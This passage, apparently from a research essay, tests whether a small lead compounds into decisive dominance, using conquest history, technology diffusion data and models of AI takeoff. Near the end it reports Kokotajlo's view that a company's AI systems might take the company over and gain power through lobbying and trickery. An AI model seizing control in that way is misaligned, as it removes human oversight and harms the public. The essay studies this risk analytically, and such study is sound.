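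Those allies are the largest omission from the popular story. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall stresses that black and native fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. According to a SuperSummary study guide, Restall lists epidemics and native disunity among five factors that together explain the outcome.

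In *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo describes how Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land, food, and a safe place to retreat. Tlaxcala's leaders had their own aims. On the march to Tenochtitlan, Cortés's army massacred the lords of Cholula, a city that had recently left an alliance with Tlaxcala to join the Aztecs. According to the history website Not Even Past, Restall later argued that the Tlaxcalans, not the Spaniards, planned the killings. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) notes that Restall now considers even the phrase "native allies" misleading, because local leaders often initiated the alliances.

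In the reading group's discussion, Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have human allies too. It might advise one side in a war between humans and somehow end up in charge. That is a reasonable answer, but it changes what the example is evidence for. The two armies at the siege of Tenochtitlan were of broadly similar size (Kokotajlo gives 80,000 to 200,000 native soldiers on Cortés's side and 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors), so a tiny force did not defeat a huge one. The surprising part is that the Spaniards ended up ruling the country when they made up only about 1 per cent of the winning army.

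Carballo attributes this to the partners' different expectations. In Mesoamerica, a dominant city usually collected tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone, whereas Spain wanted direct control. The Tlaxcalans therefore misjudged what they would get, though they kept some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century. The takeover of Mexico took much longer than the two-year conquest of Tenochtitlan.

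### Europeans in Asia and Africa

Albuquerque's campaign is Kokotajlo's best evidence that a modest advantage can be enough for conquest, because disease does not explain the Portuguese success and their opponents also had gunpowder. The Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and cannons. Malacca, the city-state Albuquerque captured in 1511, had far more people and soldiers than he did.

Albuquerque also suffered defeats. He took Goa early in 1510, lost it within months and had to retake it. In 1513 he failed to capture Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, so the plan to close the Indian Ocean's trade to everyone else remained incomplete.

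The political scientist J. C. Sharman questions how much Portugal's successes reveal about military strength, arguing in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. The great Asian states drew their wealth from land and cared little about war and trade at sea, so the Portuguese won control of the sea largely by default. On land, the Portuguese deferred to powerful rulers. A port that a large empire did not much want was a far smaller gain than the empire itself would have been.

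The cases in which Europeans committed large armies support Sharman. A review of his book in Asian Review of Books notes that Portugal and Spain's Habsburg rulers poured men and money into North Africa for little return. In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal led about 20,000 men into Morocco, where he died and lost nearly the whole force. The Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698, despite its European-style fortifications.

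Sharman's argument is less convincing for the eighteenth century. After the British East India Company won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it gained control of Bengal's taxes. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other Indian power and used its money and naval strength to defeat the southern state of Mysore. This is a clearer example of compounding than Mexico, because for several decades one conquest helped pay for the next.

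### The claim about a 30-year lead

Kokotajlo made a broader claim about modern technology in his 2019 essay on soft takeoff, arguing that several times in the last 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. He put the strongest state's lead at 400 or more Elo points, which gives an expected score of at least about 91 per cent. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910.

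Warships are his best evidence. Iron-hulled steamships made the leading fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete within another decade or so. The American Civil War showed how large such an advantage could be and how briefly it could last. On 8 March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships. The next day the Union ironclad *Monitor* fought it to a draw.

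One reader objected that the German army of 1939, fighting in 1910, would soon have run out of fuel. Germany had begun the war without enough fuel and munitions reserves to conquer Europe, and it relied on imports, including Soviet goods that tsarist Russia could not have supplied. The industries of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and reorganised its economy within a year or two. The reader argued that the tanks would stop before then, and Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right.

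The objection weakens the German example more than the general claim. A state that developed 30 years ahead of its neighbours would have built the oil wells and steelworks that its weapons needed. But the same reader offered a real war as a second counterexample. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from the Soviet war, which had ended in 1989. The United States had far better technology and far more money, but it failed to achieve its political aims.

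Even if a 30-year lead would be decisive, a small edge takes a long time to produce one. Suppose a state makes 11 years of progress for every 10 its rivals make, and the rivals copy nothing from it. It gains one year per decade, so it needs 300 years to get 30 years ahead. No state in the industrial era came close to such a lead, and Kokotajlo notes that there were always several leading powers to keep each other in check.

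If everyone advanced at ten times the industrial pace, the same 10 per cent edge would take 30 years to produce a lead equal to 30 years of industrial-era progress. At a hundred times the pace, it would take three years. Both figures still assume that rivals copy nothing from the leader, which is a strong assumption even over three years.

### Hoffman's tournament

In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), the economic historian Philip Hoffman offers a theory of how Europe's states drew ahead of much of the world without any one of them drawing far ahead of the others. Gunpowder weapons originated in China, and armies in Asia and the Middle East used them expertly, yet by the eighteenth century Europeans dominated the technology. Hoffman attributes this to a particular kind of winner-take-all tournament among European rulers. Competition alone does not explain it, because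 other regions had wars too.

In his model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P. Each must pay a fixed cost b to have an army and a tax system at all, then chooses how many troops and weapons to add. The chance of winning is proportional to the force each ruler brings, as in Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 1. If raising a unit of force costs one ruler c₁ and the other a larger amount c₂, both are willing to fight only if

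P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)².

For both rulers to compete, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost if their costs are equal, nine times if one pays twice as much as the other for the same force, and sixteen times if one pays three times as much. A ruler at too great a disadvantage stays out, like the follower who drops out of a patent race, and the stronger ruler then has little reason to spend heavily on better weapons.

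In this model, military spending drives improvement because rulers learn from fighting and copy whatever worked best. Progress therefore depends on rivals staying fairly evenly matched. The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, on Hoffman's later book, adds that if one state had been much stronger, it might have absorbed the others or deterred them from fighting. The wars also had to be fought with a technology that could still be improved a lot, and gunpowder was new enough for that.

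If such rivalry improved an army's firepower by 1 per cent a year, armies would have about 12 times the firepower after 250 years. A region with no improvement would fall far behind, but the ratio between two rivals who copied each other would stay close to 1. A small edge at the start of the tournament could win a war or a province, but it did not compound into a lasting lead over the other competitors, because they soon copied the winner's better guns.

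Sharman disputes how much these improvements contributed to early conquests. In *Myths of military revolution*, he points out that expeditions overseas lacked the large armies and new tactics of European warfare and relied on local support. Hoffman and Sharman can both be partly right, because they best explain different periods. Hoffman told History News Network that Europeans conquered 84 per cent of the globe between 1492 and 1914. The historian Daniel Headrick put their share at 35 per cent in 1800, so more than half of the expansion came after that, when even Sharman accepts that industrial technology gave Europe a military advantage. Hoffman's model explains little about Cortés, who fought with a few cannons before most of the improvements.

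### The Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is a purer test of technology, because neither epidemics nor large numbers of local recruits can explain the result. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses it to illustrate the value of a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and by his account the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

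In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition lost about one tank for every hundred Iraq lost. The two armies were so close in size that Lanchester's square law, which describes how a larger army wears down a smaller one, cannot explain this. Aschenbrenner credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and gunsights. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. For such a lead to match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance roughly 7 to 30 times as fast as it did before 1991. The comparison therefore depends on AI first causing that acceleration.

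In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military scholar Stephen Biddle argued instead that better technology produced such a lopsided result only because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes. He agreed that the result was extraordinary. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967.

Some Iraqi units piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which revealed their positions without stopping American shells. Others posted no lookouts far enough forward to warn of an attack. American crews with thermal sights could see and hit such targets from farther away than the Iraqis could fire back. In the computer simulations Biddle used of one tank battle, 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided their mistakes, and also when the Americans lacked their best equipment.

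Biddle also compared units within the coalition. Many US Marines fought in older tanks without the army's advanced sights, yet their losses were very low too. If technology alone had decided the war, the Marines should have done noticeably worse. His evidence suggests that the same technological lead would have been worth much less against a competent opponent, though it doesn't show that the lead was unimportant.

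The advantage was also large from the start of the war, rather than growing out of a small edge during it. The United States had a far larger economy than Iraq and had spent decades developing its weapons, and the coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The victory was decisive only in a narrow sense, since it freed Kuwait but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years. After the United States overthrew him in 2003, it spent years fighting insurgents who had no comparable technology.

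### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. He argues that three such successes from one small region can hardly be a coincidence. But a search for famous conquerors finds people who won, so it cannot show how often people with the same advantages failed.

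Many Spanish expeditions failed. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba took about 110 men to Yucatán, where the Maya killed around half of them. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force that Cortés defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with some 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with about 600, wandered for years without finding an empire to seize, and died along with roughly half his men. Lovell's *Death in the Snow*, one of the books Dyck reviews, concerns Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the conquest of Mexico who tried to take part of Peru for himself in 1534. He lost many of his followers in the Andes and sold his ships and equipment to Pizarro's partner.

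When someone asked Kokotajlo about failed expeditions, he estimated that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the Americas had no other empires on the scale of the Aztec and Inca ones. This is a fair reply, since de Soto had no such empire to capture. If one counts empires instead of expeditions, the Spaniards won both times. The Maya are harder to fit into this account because they had no single emperor to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

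Counting by expedition gives a very different success rate from counting by empire, partly because the Spaniards could try again. Pizarro turned back from two voyages before the one that reached the Inca emperor. Spain lost a few hundred men in a defeat, whereas the defenders could not attack Spain and could lose everything in one failure. If an empire has a 90 per cent chance of repelling each expedition, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of repelling ten in a row. An attacker whose homeland is out of reach can therefore be the weaker side in every encounter and still be likely to win eventually.

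## Why leads close: copying, catch-up and coalitions

Copying is one of the main reasons technological leads shrink. A rival that survives its first defeats can often adopt part of what beat it. The Aztecs and Incas lost their capitals before they could breed horses or learn to work iron, but the Mapuche of southern Chile had more time. They were fighting on horseback within a few decades of the Spaniards' arrival, and they stayed independent until the 1880s.

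### What it costs to copy

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first measurements of how much cheaper it is to copy a product than to invent it. They collected figures on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and for the other 14 they used the innovators' estimates. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, a legal copy cost about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent as long.

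At those averages, a dollar spent on copying buys about 1.54 times as much progress as a dollar spent on invention. The lead therefore shrinks if the leader outspends its follower by only 10 per cent, and the leader would have to spend 54 per cent more than the follower to maintain it. If a follower ten years behind copied each step in 70 per cent of the time the leader needed, it would catch up in about 23 years. It would then have nothing ahead of it to copy.

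The cost of copying varied widely. For about half the products, a copy cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the original, and for one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than developing the original. Often this was because the innovator had gained know-how from making similar products, and its patents did not reveal that know-how. Patents gave limited protection. Rivals copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically added only 11 per cent to the cost of copying. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish what it had kept secret.

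Copying also limits how far a lead can compound. Without copying, the ratio between two rivals that grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year rises without limit. If copying removes 4 per cent of the logarithm of that ratio each year, the ratio levels off at about 1.28. In general, the logarithm settles at a/d, where a is the leader's advantage in growth rate and d is the fraction of the logarithm that copying removes each year. The 4 per cent is only a rough guide, taken from *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, in which Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converged at about that rate.

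### How long countries take

Countries have usually been much slower than firms to adopt new technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

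Comin and Mestieri separated the date when a technology arrives in a country from how heavily the country then uses it. Telephone lines relative to the size of the economy follow a similarly shaped curve in most countries. The curve lies further to the right if a country got telephones late, and lower if it uses few of them. The average delay before a technology arrived fell from 130 years for mechanical cotton spindles, which date from 1779, to 36 for cars and 6 for the internet. Delays measured for the newest technologies had to be short, since nobody could yet have observed a 50-year delay for a technology invented in 1983, but the decline began long before that.

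Although delays in adopting new technologies shortened, differences in how intensively countries used them grew. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was larger for recent technologies than for old ones. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, technology accounts for about three-quarters of that increase, mostly through late arrival in the nineteenth century and lighter use in the twentieth. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a more recent paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, finds early signs that use is converging for technologies introduced since 2000.

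Incomes can also diverge while the lag stays constant, because a given lag leaves a follower proportionally further behind when growth is faster. A country that is always 42 years behind has about two-thirds of the leader's income if the leader grows at 1 per cent a year, but only about 44 per cent if the leader grows at 2 per cent.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain had one of the largest technological leads in history. According to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9 per cent in 1750 to 22.9 per cent in 1880. By 1900 it had fallen to 18.5 per cent, behind the United States at 23.6 per cent.

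British governments tried hard to keep the technology at home. According to Grove Atlantic, Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries in 1719 and penalised anyone who tried to entice them away. Later laws banned the export of textile machinery, metalworking tools and much else. But the simplest way to steal an invention was to bribe a skilled worker. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how France employed John Holker, an exile from near Manchester, who spent decades recruiting English workmen and collecting samples of tools and products.

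Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on research by the historian David Jeremy. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools. When American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he answered with a line of satirical verse about oaths, and they laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

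Jeremy concludes that the restrictions became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Many manufacturers opposed them, partly because they wanted to sell machines abroad. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last bans on exporting machinery in 1843.

The table shows how far ahead Britain was in industrial output per person. It uses the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates, as reprinted by Macmillan.

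| Britain's output per person as a multiple of that in | 1750 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 1.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| United States | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| China | 1.3 | 16 | 38 |
| India | 1.4 | 21 | 58 |

Britain's economic lead over its rivals compounded only while they grew more slowly. From 1750 to 1860, Britain's output per person grew by about 1.7 per cent a year and Germany's by 0.6. That advantage of roughly one percentage point, sustained for 110 years, raised Britain's output per person from 1.3 times Germany's to 4.3 times. Over the next 53 years Britain grew by 1.1 per cent a year and Germany by 3.3, which reversed nearly all of Britain's relative gain.

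In the same period, China and India fell much further behind. (Bairoch's figures for them are so small that, because of rounding, the ratio for India in 1913 could be anywhere from about 46 to 77.) Industrial output per person also fell by more than half in both countries. Cheap factory cloth displaced hand spinners and weavers, and India, under British rule, could not set its own tariffs to protect them. The leader's growth therefore weakened some followers while others were catching up.

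Part of the difference was who could learn from British methods. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from Grace's Guide, notes that machines and drawings were often not enough without experienced engineers to explain them. Belgium had a head start because the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill began building textile machines there around 1800.

Written knowledge could also help countries catch up. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, found that only countries and colonies where people had access to written technical knowledge shifted towards industries that could use the new technology. In Japan this shift began only after the government had translated and published a vast amount of such knowledge. Japan then went from exporting raw materials to exporting manufactures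 in less than 15 years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024). But in Macmillan's figures, its share of world manufacturing was still only 2.4 per cent in 1900, lower than in 1800.

### Ding's case for diffusion over invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more power by spreading a technology through its economy than by inventing it first. He thinks the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can raise productivity in many industries but take decades to spread. This differs from a common view that a country pulls ahead by dominating a new industry, such as cotton or steel, and collecting the profits while it has little competition. If Ding is right, a country can manage without the best scientists, but it needs many ordinary engineers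 and technicians who can adapt the technology to local uses.

Suppose a technology raises output by half wherever people use it. If the country that invented it uses it in a fifth of its economy, total output rises by 10 per cent. A rival that starts later but uses it in three-fifths of its economy gains 30 per cent.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and made nearly all synthetic dyes. The United States was behind in chemistry but spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through much of its manufacturing, and it was the United States that overtook Britain. Ding sees the same pattern a century later, when Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip. Many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States economically, but American firms made wider use of computers.

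Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, explains Japan's stall differently. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving production processes. Frey argues that close coordination between Japanese firms suited refining production, but not searching for new products once innovation shifted to software. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that a country that catches up will not necessarily take the next lead.

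Ding's theory fits Comin and Mestieri's finding that differences in how intensively countries used technology drove divergence in the twentieth century. But three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the countries differed in other ways. By 1900, the United States had a much larger population than Britain and abundant land, coal and iron. Widespread use matters less for a weapon, because a few copies might be enough to defeat an enemy whose economy is just as advanced.

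### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. This monopoly is probably the closest any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals, but the United States did not use it to stop them from building their own bombs.

The lead was short partly because of espionage. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists who worked on the American bomb, passed information about its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely followed the one used on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb was possible, which later secrecy could not hide. American officials expected the lead to last longer, and in July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the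 most likely date for a first Soviet test.

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had few bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. Several dozen people needed about two days to assemble each one, and in 1948 only some 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

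The small stockpile is therefore one explanation for American restraint. Another is that leaders thought they had years left to decide. A third is that the public wanted its soldiers home, and an unprovoked attack on a recent ally would have horrified many Americans and alienated friendly governments. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald also emphasises a moral taboo against using nuclear weapons, though it was still weak in the 1940s.

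By mid-1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, yet American officials again rejected a preventive war. This suggests that the earlier shortage of bombs was not the only reason for their restraint. NSC-68, a major policy paper of that year, argued against preventive war on the grounds that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet Union give in and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

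The nuclear monopoly did not give the United States much control over Soviet behaviour either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the Americans and British responded by flying in supplies. Nuclear weapons were of limited use in this dispute because the Soviet government could reasonably doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war over road and rail access to the city.

### Coalitions against a leader

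Weaker rivals can also close a lead by combining their strength. According to balance-of-power theory, states tend to join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them. Several European coalitions against Napoleon failed before one drove him from power in 1814.

Suppose a leader has 30 units of strength and seven rivals have 10 each, and that contests follow Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 2. If all seven rivals join forces against the leader, the leader wins 16 per cent of the time. If the leader fights them one at a time and adds each loser's strength to its own, it defeats all seven 76 per cent of the time.

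Each rival still has a reason to stay out. Six of them together would beat the leader 80 per cent of the time, and the seventh would raise that only to 84 per cent. If fighting would weaken those who take part, each would prefer to leave it to the other six, and if enough of them stay out, the coalition never forms. Rivals may also distrust one another more than they fear the leader, or misjudge which state is the greater threat. The Tlaxcalans, for example, joined Cortés against the Aztecs, the dominant power they knew, and helped to establish Spanish rule, which was more intrusive.

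In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years, most of them far from modern Europe, where the theory originated. They found no general tendency towards balance. Sometimes states failed to unite against a rising power, and sometimes they tried and lost. When leaders stopped short of dominating everyone, it was often because they could not govern what they had conquered or because new powers had entered from outside the region. Eight cases are too few to establish how often balancing fails, but they show that a coalition cannot be relied on to form in time.

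Qin, which unified China in 221 BC, is one of their clearest examples of failure. In the mid-fourth century BC, it was one of seven major states and not the strongest. Its rise began with copying. The reformer Shang Yang came from the state of Wei, which had pioneered some of the changes he introduced in Qin from 356 BC. Qin registered its population, taxed and conscripted people more directly, and gave soldiers rank and land for success in battle.

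Qin's rivals formed several alliances against it. One forced Qin to give back territory in 296 BC, but members kept leaving to settle their own quarrels or make a separate peace. In 284 BC several of them even joined Qin in attacking Qi, the other leading power, which never fully recovered. Qin later made it policy to befriend distant states while attacking nearby ones, and it bribed officials to keep its opponents apart.

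Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the remaining six states. Qi stood aside while the other five fell, then surrendered almost without a fight. The political scientist Victoria Hui, one of Wohlforth's co-authors, argues that Qin won by combining internal reform with ruthless diplomacy. Unification came about 135 years after Shang Yang's first reforms, with many setbacks along the way. The Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years later, but the Han dynasty soon reunited most of the territory.

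### When a leader can stay ahead

Copying is slower when a leader can profit from a technology without revealing how it works. China exported silk for many centuries before silkworm eggs reached the Byzantine empire around 550, because buyers could not learn from the cloth how to make it. A spinning machine was much easier to copy once a foreign buyer had one. Secrecy can also be expensive. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that to outgrow the rest of the world, a country leading in AI would have to block profitable sales by its own companies.

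A leader may instead control something that followers need and cannot make. The United States and Britain tried this with the atomic bomb by buying up uranium ore from 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, believed that a lack of good ore would hold the Soviet Union back for many years, but the Soviets found enough in eastern Europe and on their own territory. Modern chip-making equipment may be a more effective bottleneck than uranium ore. A competent workshop could build a spinning jenny, but chip-making equipment contains thousands of parts, many of which only a few specialised firms in different countries can make.

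Faster growth on both sides helps the leader if copying does not speed up as well. In the earlier example, growth rates of 3 and 2 per cent and a copying rate of 4 per cent gave a ratio that levelled off at 1.28. If the growth rates rise to 30 and 20 per cent and copying stays at 4 per cent, the ratio levels off at about 7.4. If the copying rate also rises tenfold, to 40 per cent, the ratio levels off at about 1.2.

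Followers also lose time if they respond only once the lead is obvious. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*'s model of two competing blocs, a weak early response works better than a strong late one. Fast growth makes this worse for coalitions, because they need time to form. If the leader with 30 units grows at 3 per cent a year and its seven rivals grow at 2 per cent, the rivals have about 87 years before the leader is stronger than all of them combined. If the rates are 30 and 20 per cent, they have less than 11 years.

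## What models say about a lead during AI takeoff

Rivals need time to copy a leader or form a coalition against it, and a fast AI takeoff might not leave them enough. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so researchers use simplified models to work out whether the leader would pull away. The results depend mostly on how much of its progress the leader can keep to itself and how strongly progress speeds up further progress.

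### Hoarded ideas

In a 2019 model by Kokotajlo, a single AI project can become dominant without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard and all published ideas, but not its rivals' hoards. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100 more, and each of nine rivals has hoarded 50. The rivals' hoards may add up to 450 ideas, but each rival can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If knowing more ideas leads to faster discovery, the leader's hoard also grows faster than any rival's.

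Projects that keep their discoveries secret still lose some to leaks and spying, but Kokotajlo argued that research could become 10 to 100 times faster while leaks and spying sped up much less, because people and their institutions would be much the same as before. He also doubted that the leader would have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, had kept operating without ever making a profit, and by his estimate was losing about a billion dollars a year. Rivals could pool their research, but he expected that to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more, even in a takeoff that resembled a faster Industrial Revolution.

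Within months he found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from around January 2021 (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

If every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing, because it knows more and so discovers more. But the follower goes through the same stages at the same pace, a fixed time later. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating on a slip road. The distance between them increases, but a car that entered three seconds after the other is still three seconds behind when it reaches the motorway.

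The result changes if most ideas are public. When 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research speeds up the leader and the follower equally and provides nine-tenths of their acceleration. The gap in capability between them grows only slightly, and the follower takes less and less time to reach the leader's current level.

In a simple version of the model, two projects are about equally productive, each discovers ideas in proportion to what it knows, and a fraction s of the leader's new ideas are its own. When the pace of discovery has risen X-fold, the lead in ideas has grown by a factor of X^s and the lead in time has shrunk by a factor of X^(1−s). The table starts from a lead of one year.

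| Leader's own share of its new ideas | Lead in ideas, pace up 10-fold | Lead in time, pace up 10-fold | Lead in ideas, pace up 100-fold | Lead in time, pace up 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times as large | 7 weeks | 1.6 times as large | 6 days |
| 30% | 2 times | 10 weeks | 4 times | 15 days |
| 50% | 3.2 times | 16 weeks | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 100% | 10 times | 1 year | 100 times | 1 year |

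Kokotajlo's original argument depended on the lead in time not shrinking. He had assumed that a 30-year lead was decisive at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, so three years would be enough at ten times that pace, and a project that started with a three-year lead would only have to keep it. But if a tenth of the project's new ideas are its own, its lead shrinks to about 20 weeks as the pace rises tenfold. It starts with a tenth of the 30 years it needs and ends with about an eighth of the three years it then needs. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. A leader might attract more talent and investment, or lobby for rules that hold back its competitors, but these advantages would have to be very strong to make up for the shrinking lead.

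He still held part of the argument. He thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, and that leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He also thought a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

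The 30 per cent row of the table doesn't support that last claim, since the lead in time still shrinks, but the table assumes a follower nearly as productive as the leader. Suppose that 70 of the leader's every 100 new ideas are public and 30 are its own, while its closest rival adds only five of its own to the same 70. The rival gains 75 ideas for every 100 the leader gains, so the ratio of the leader's total to the rival's approaches 1.33. If the leader's ideas double every year, that is a lasting lead of about five months, which is within Kokotajlo's range. A 30 per cent share might therefore be enough if no rival had a comparable one.

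If a company took control of the United States government, Kokotajlo expected it to do so through lobbying, activism and some trickery, all aided by advanced technology, rather than by winning a war. He expected that the company's own AI systems would usually have taken it over first. A company far weaker than the state could succeed in this way, much as the Spaniards came to rule a Mexico that they could not have conquered alone.

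One reader asked Kokotajlo whether the power to dominate might depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time. He replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky" on this point. He wanted evidence that the lead needed to dominate, measured in years, had shrunk as fast as the number of new ideas per year had grown. The historical cases he relied on are too few and too disputed to show this.

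### How a fixed lag becomes a large ratio

The difference in capability between two rivals can also grow while the time lag between them stays constant. If their growth rates rise as they advance, the leader always grows faster because it reaches each stage first.

Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case. Here the percentage growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy that has doubled grows twice as fast in percentage terms as before. Its size at time t is

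Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting size and k is a constant. When t reaches 1/(kY₀), the denominator is zero and the formula gives an infinite size. This is the blow-up point.

Size is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up point. If the leader has d years left and a rival on the same curve is six months behind, the rival has d + 0.5 years left, so the leader is (d + 0.5)/d times as large as the rival.

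| Leader's time left | Leader's growth since the start | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | – | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 2.5-fold | 1.25 |
| 1 year | 5-fold | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 10-fold | 2 |
| 1 month | 60-fold | 7 |
| 18 days | about 100-fold | 11 |

The follower is exactly six months behind in every row. At the start, that lag amounts to a 10 per cent edge in size for the leader. Under this kind of growth, the small edge compounds into a large one, even though the follower grows as fast at each stage as the leader did.

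No real process reaches the blow-up point. Shortages of energy or materials, or the time that experiments and construction take, would slow growth first. The eventual lead therefore depends on how much the leader grows before the slowdown. If the ratio starts at r and the leader grows X-fold, the ratio becomes 1 + (r − 1)X. A leader with a 10 per cent edge has to grow tenfold to become twice as large as its rival, and 990-fold to become a hundred times as large.

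If growth then stops at a ceiling, the follower reaches the same ceiling six months later and the lead disappears. A large ratio would make the leader far superior for a short time, and the lasting effect would depend on how it used that time. Whether AI research speeds itself up enough to produce this kind of growth is a separate, empirical question.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

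Tom Davidson applied the hyperbolic formula to national economies in a 2025 analysis for Forethought, a research organisation. A country can't easily turn extra output into extra workers today, but it could with robots for physical work and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output. The largest economy would then grow fastest and could eventually produce over 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone. The analysis assumes that AGI would greatly speed up growth, which Davidson notes most economists do not expect.

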